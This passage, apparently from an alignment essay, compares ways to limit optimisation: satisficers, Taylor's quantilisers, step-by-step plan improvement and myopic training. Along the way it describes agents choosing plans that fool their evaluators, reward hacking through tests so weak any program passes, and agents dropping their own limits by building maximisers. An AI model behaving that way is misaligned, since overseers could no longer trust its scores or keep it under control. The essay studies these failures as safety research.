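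Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could face this problem, because they would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. Among people, reputation and the difficulty of making an unbreakable promise limit races to commit first. He thinks software could make devastating commitments more easily, by changing its own code. He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and he isn't certain that the problem is large. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he had been unable to commit himself to anything.

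A race to commit early is especially bad for an agent that worries about its own evaluator, because any commitment is a plan that the evaluator has approved, and an early one relies on the judgement the agent had when it knew least. If value-child had bound himself to follow the advice of the first medical book he read, he would have remained committed to the operation even after he learned better.

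*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first proposed that an agent could resist the pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The essay now claims only that its method can stop a small overlap between two sides' demands, like the $1.67, from escalating into disaster. Another proposal is a compulsory delay during which commitments don't bind. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others do. The delay gives the two bargainers a chance to discover that their demands add up to more than $10, but it could also start a new race over the final decisions.

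## What could replace a search over all plans, and at what cost?

An agent that does not score every possible plan still needs a way to choose one. Researchers have proposed several methods in which the agent deliberately accepts a lower score in the hope of a better result. Each method needs a safeguard against plans that fool the scoring, and an agent that can change itself might stop using it.

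### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficer sets a threshold and accepts any plan that scores above it, rather than seeking the highest score. A plan that fools the evaluator still passes every threshold that a good plan can pass, so the risk of choosing such a plan depends on how many good plans also pass. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of 10¹² possible plans fool the evaluator, the best genuine plan scores 10, and the agent picks at random among the plans that pass.

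| Threshold | Genuine plans that pass | Chance of picking a fooling plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 billion | 1 in a million |
| 9 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Above 10 | None | 100% |

A satisficer is fairly safe here if its aims are modest, but little better than a maximiser if they are high. The researcher who argued that reflective agents avoid plans that fool them saw the same problem in an agent that seeks diamonds, since a random plan that yields more than some high number of diamonds might still tend to involve building hostile superintelligences.

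The random pick was also an extra assumption. A satisficer may take any acceptable plan, including the highest-scoring one, so a maximiser whose best plan passes the threshold is also a satisficer.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which starts from a distribution over actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the distribution allows.

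Suppose the distribution contains four plans.

| Plan | Base probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| Careful improvement | 30% | 6 | 6 |
| Clever improvement | 9.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Fooling plan | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The results depend on q.

| q | Chance of the fooling plan | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,005 | 5.0 |
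| 0.1 | 1% | 10,008 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100,007 | 7.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 |

When q is 0.01, the clever improvement straddles the cut-off. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), such a plan gets just enough probability to fill the fraction.

The best of these settings is 0.1, but the scores don't show this because they keep rising as q falls. Demski and Garrabrant compare the acceptable level of risk to a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance, but the danger also grows until the method fails, possibly suddenly.

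What a quantiliser offers in return is a guarantee. Let P be the base distribution and Q the quantiliser's. Discarding all but the top fraction q can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/q, so for any cost C that is never negative,

$$E_Q[C]=\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,C(a)=\frac{E_P[C]}{q}$$

If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an action from a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are dangerous or why.

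MIRI adds that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. A strategy that multiplies any action's probability by more than 1/q breaks the guarantee, because all the cost might lie in that action. A quantiliser gets the highest expected score under that cap because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1.

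Other kinds of soft optimisation, meaning methods that pursue a score without maximising it, give weaker guarantees. For example, developers often limit a model's KL divergence from its starting distribution. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, about 4.6, from its base distribution. An agent that only had to meet the same KL limit could raise an action's probability from one in a million to 38 per cent.

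### Where does the trusted distribution come from?

Demski and Garrabrant ask this question, and the guarantee is of little use without an answer. The usual suggestion is to train a model on what people do, then ask it what a good person attempting the task would do. The model might instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good, or a well-meaning biologist whose invention makes an engineered pandemic more likely. One writer discussing the idea also worried that drawing many samples and keeping the best might select what a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist would write.

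Showing by testing that the distribution's risk of disaster is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a disaster, and the designers would have to recognise a disaster if one happened.

The guarantee is also weakest where the agent would be most useful. If a person would solve a problem only once in a billion attempts, the agent is likely to solve it only if q is around one in a billion. At that setting, any disaster that a person would cause once in a billion attempts could become certain without violating the bound. More selection brings diminishing returns. If true values follow a normal distribution and the scores are accurate, the top 10 per cent of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1 per cent 2.67, and the top millionth 4.95. Going from the top 1 per cent to the top millionth less than doubles the benefit, while the permitted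 risk grows 10,000-fold.

A critic described a quantiliser as practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must specify its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, which is under 7 bits for q = 0.01. He considered the proposal a failure because MIRI had already looked at restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and had not been satisfied. His comparison accounts for the amount of selection but not for the base distribution, on which the whole guarantee depends.

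MIRI reports two further weaknesses that Taylor found. Quantilisers do badly in repeated games, where small risks can multiply. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps in a row, and a person would take each one with an independent probability of 10 per cent. The person would cause the disaster one time in a million. If each step also scores in the top 10 per cent, an agent that quantilises every step with q = 0.1 takes all six and always causes the disaster. Quantilising the whole sequence at once keeps the risk to one in 100,000 at most, but selects much less strongly at each step.

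Quantilisers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If people's ordinary actions cause great harm and equally great good, the two may cancel out on average, but a quantiliser can multiply the harm by 1/q without keeping the good.

One proposed refinement discards the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom, because the worst overestimates are probably at the top. In the example with four plans, discarding the top 0.1 per cent and taking the next best plan would give a true value of 8. But the agent would have to know where in the ranking the plans that fool it end, and a participant in a related discussion reported that the best cut-off can be sensitive to small errors in the agent's beliefs about its own mistakes.

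### Would the agent keep its own limits?

A satisficer has no reason to avoid building a maximiser, because doing so is an excellent way to pass its threshold. Most of the formal results about trusting one's successors don't solve this problem. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results they survey cover only limited procedures such as satisficers, and a satisficer would accept a maximiser that passed the threshold as its successor.

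MIRI thinks a quantiliser might avoid this problem because maximising, though a good way to satisfice, isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If the base distribution gives a very low probability to handing decisions to a maximiser, the agent will rarely do it. Suppose a person would build a maximiser in one decision out of a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. It would probably reach that limit, because building a maximiser would score very highly. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of building at least one would then be 63 per cent. The protection also disappears if the agent imitates AI engineers, since building stronger optimisers is part of their job.

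Demski and Garrabrant are more doubtful. They say a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents. A smaller q always looks better by the agent's own scores. The designers set the limit because they distrust the evaluator, and the agent doesn't share that distrust.

An agent that did share it could have a reason to quantilise. Suppose it knows only that its evaluator overrates actions by at most c on average across the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant point out that quantilising raises the average overestimate to at most c/q. The true value of the agent's actions is therefore, on average, at least their average score minus c/q.

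In the example with four plans, c is 0.1 per cent of 1,000,000, or 1,000. Subtracting 1,000/q from the average scores gives the true values of 5.0, 7.9, 7.2 and 0. The agent would choose q = 0.1 for its own benefit, and would want its successors to do the same as long as they knew no more than it did about the evaluator's mistakes.

Estimating c is the hard part. If the fooling plan came up once in a billion draws and scored 10¹², c would still be 1,000, but an agent with records of a million decisions would almost certainly have seen no errors.

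### Improving one plan at a time

The researcher who defended reflective agents took a different approach. Instead of limiting how strongly the agent selects, the researcher sketched a program in which the agent improves one plan step by step. In outline, it works like this:

```
PLAN:
   start with the plan "do nothing"
   predict its consequences and score them for diamonds
   repeat:
      draw five possible changes from a generative model
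      predict the consequences of each changed plan
      adopt the first change that raises the score
   when no change helps, carry out the plan
```

A plan can include thinking as well as acting. For example, the agent might change its plan by adding a step that looks for better ways to synthesise diamond, using a different search method and starting plan. The agent predicts what this step will lead to before taking it, so it can reject a search it expects to end in a fooling plan.

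The researcher said that the program leaves a lot out. A real agent would reason and update asynchronously rather than in a fixed loop. The program is also simply given a world model, a generator of useful changes and a learned concept of a diamond, which are the parts designers find hardest to build.

It also still compares scores. The agent adopts a change only if the evaluator rates the new plan higher, so each step favours changes that the evaluator overrates, as the optimiser's curse would suggest. Once no available change would improve the plan, any change the agent adopts is a mistake. A plan that fools the evaluator would also be hard to leave, because no accurately scored change could beat its score.

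The generator and the agent's stopping point keep repeated improvement from turning into a search over all plans. Suppose one suggested change in a million leads to a fooling plan. After 20 rounds of five suggestions, the chance that the agent has met one is about one in 10,000. After a million rounds, it is over 99 per cent. The program sets no limit on the number of rounds and stops only when the suggestions no longer help. An agent could add a limit itself, or decide after each round whether another is worth the risk.

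Lack of time won't necessarily protect the agent either. The critic of the planning component pointed out that some algorithms find the top-scoring option without examining every option. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, with ten possible actions at each. Each step gets a score that depends only on the action and on which of ten states the world is in, and the plan's score is the sum of these. There are 10¹⁰⁰ plans, but an agent that works backwards from the last step can find the best one after about 10,000 calculations. If the evaluator overrates a plan enough to give it the top score, this method will find that plan, just as an exhaustive search would.

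The critic also saw no reason why the plans an agent skips to save time should be the ones that would fool it. He argued that an agent with a better world model would find more good plans, but also more plans that fool it. His opponent replied that an agent can decide what to think about next and deliberately rule out large parts of the search. The critic answered that if designers knew which parts to rule out, they would already be halfway to solving alignment. This seems too pessimistic about avoiding self-deception, because an agent can reject a whole method without identifying the plans that make it dangerous. It is still a fair objection to the program, because the program doesn't say how the agent would recognise a dangerous method.

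The program's limits should be more stable than a quantiliser's if the agent's predictions are good. The agent treats switching to an exhaustive search like any other change to the plan, and rejects it if it predicts that switching would lead to fewer diamonds. If the agent wrongly predicts more diamonds, nothing else in the program stops it from switching.

### Does restraint lose to argmax?

A commenter on the original essays argued that if two AIs start with equal capabilities and resources and compete economically, one that gives up argmax, or the closest approximation it can manage, will lose to one that doesn't.

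The researcher replied that the opposite is true. An agent that searches every possible plan has to strengthen its evaluator against plans that would fool it, so it spends effort both finding those plans and guarding against them. The reply relies on Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, under which designers should never run a computation that looks for ways to harm or outwit them. In Arbital's example, nobody builds a toaster with one part that heats the bread and another that cools it.

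Some of this disagreement is about what "approximating argmax" means. It can mean getting results as good as possible, which a reflective agent does when it avoids a bad search method. It can also mean searching as widely as possible for a high score, and a maximiser that does this may get worse results than a more careful agent. The researcher insisted on this distinction, telling another reader that being good at achieving goals is not closely tied to approximating argmax.

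The commenter's worry still applies in a milder form, because a competitor could gain an advantage by searching somewhat more than is prudent, without searching every plan. Suppose a careful agent earns 8 in each round, while a bolder one earns 9 but has a one-in-1,000 chance of ruin in each round. About 90 per cent of the bolder agents survive the first 100 rounds and are ahead at that point, but fewer than 1 per cent survive 5,000. Investors who look only at the first 100 rounds would back the bolder design, and its developers might back it despite knowing the risk if other people would suffer most of the harm.

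Opinions about how much restraint reduces performance vary with what the designers restrict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, predicts that making agents optimise less strongly for their target would reduce performance significantly, because a uniform limit weakens all of their planning and execution. It doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify that loss. This is a judgement about the whole approach, not a measured comparison between a quantiliser and a maximiser.

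The report presents limiting how far ahead an agent plans as more promising. In myopic training, developers never adjust a model based on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so they don't reward early steps that set up a later trick. The report cites 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this training, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approves of each step, avoided multi-step reward hacking. One task was test-driven development, where a programmer writes the tests before the program. A model trained only on the final result could learn to write tests so weak that any program would pass. Myopic training removes the reward for doing this, but the overseer can still approve a bad step by mistake.

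*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues that some limits barely reduce a system's usefulness. People often accept less capability in exchange for reliability, and hardly anyone today would pay for a system that plans billions of years ahead. Filling the universe with paperclips would require such a long horizon, but useful work doesn't. This is a good argument against very long horizons, but it is less reassuring about shorter ones, because a company could well profit from an agent that planned several years ahead.

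An experiment could test the commenter's claim against the researcher's. Two planners would get the same world model, evaluator and computing budget. One would search as widely as it could, using part of that budget for any improvements to its evaluator, while the other would choose how to search and when to stop. The experimenters would judge both by true results that neither planner could see, then repeat the test with larger budgets. If the wide searcher stayed ahead as its budget grew, the commenter would be right about tasks of that kind. If its true results peaked and then fell while the other planner's kept rising, that would support the researcher. Experiments on over-optimised reward models have measured such a peak and fall, but those systems couldn't choose how to search. The evaluator's flaws would also have to be natural, because experimenters who planted plans that fool it would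 be deciding how often the wide searcher lost.
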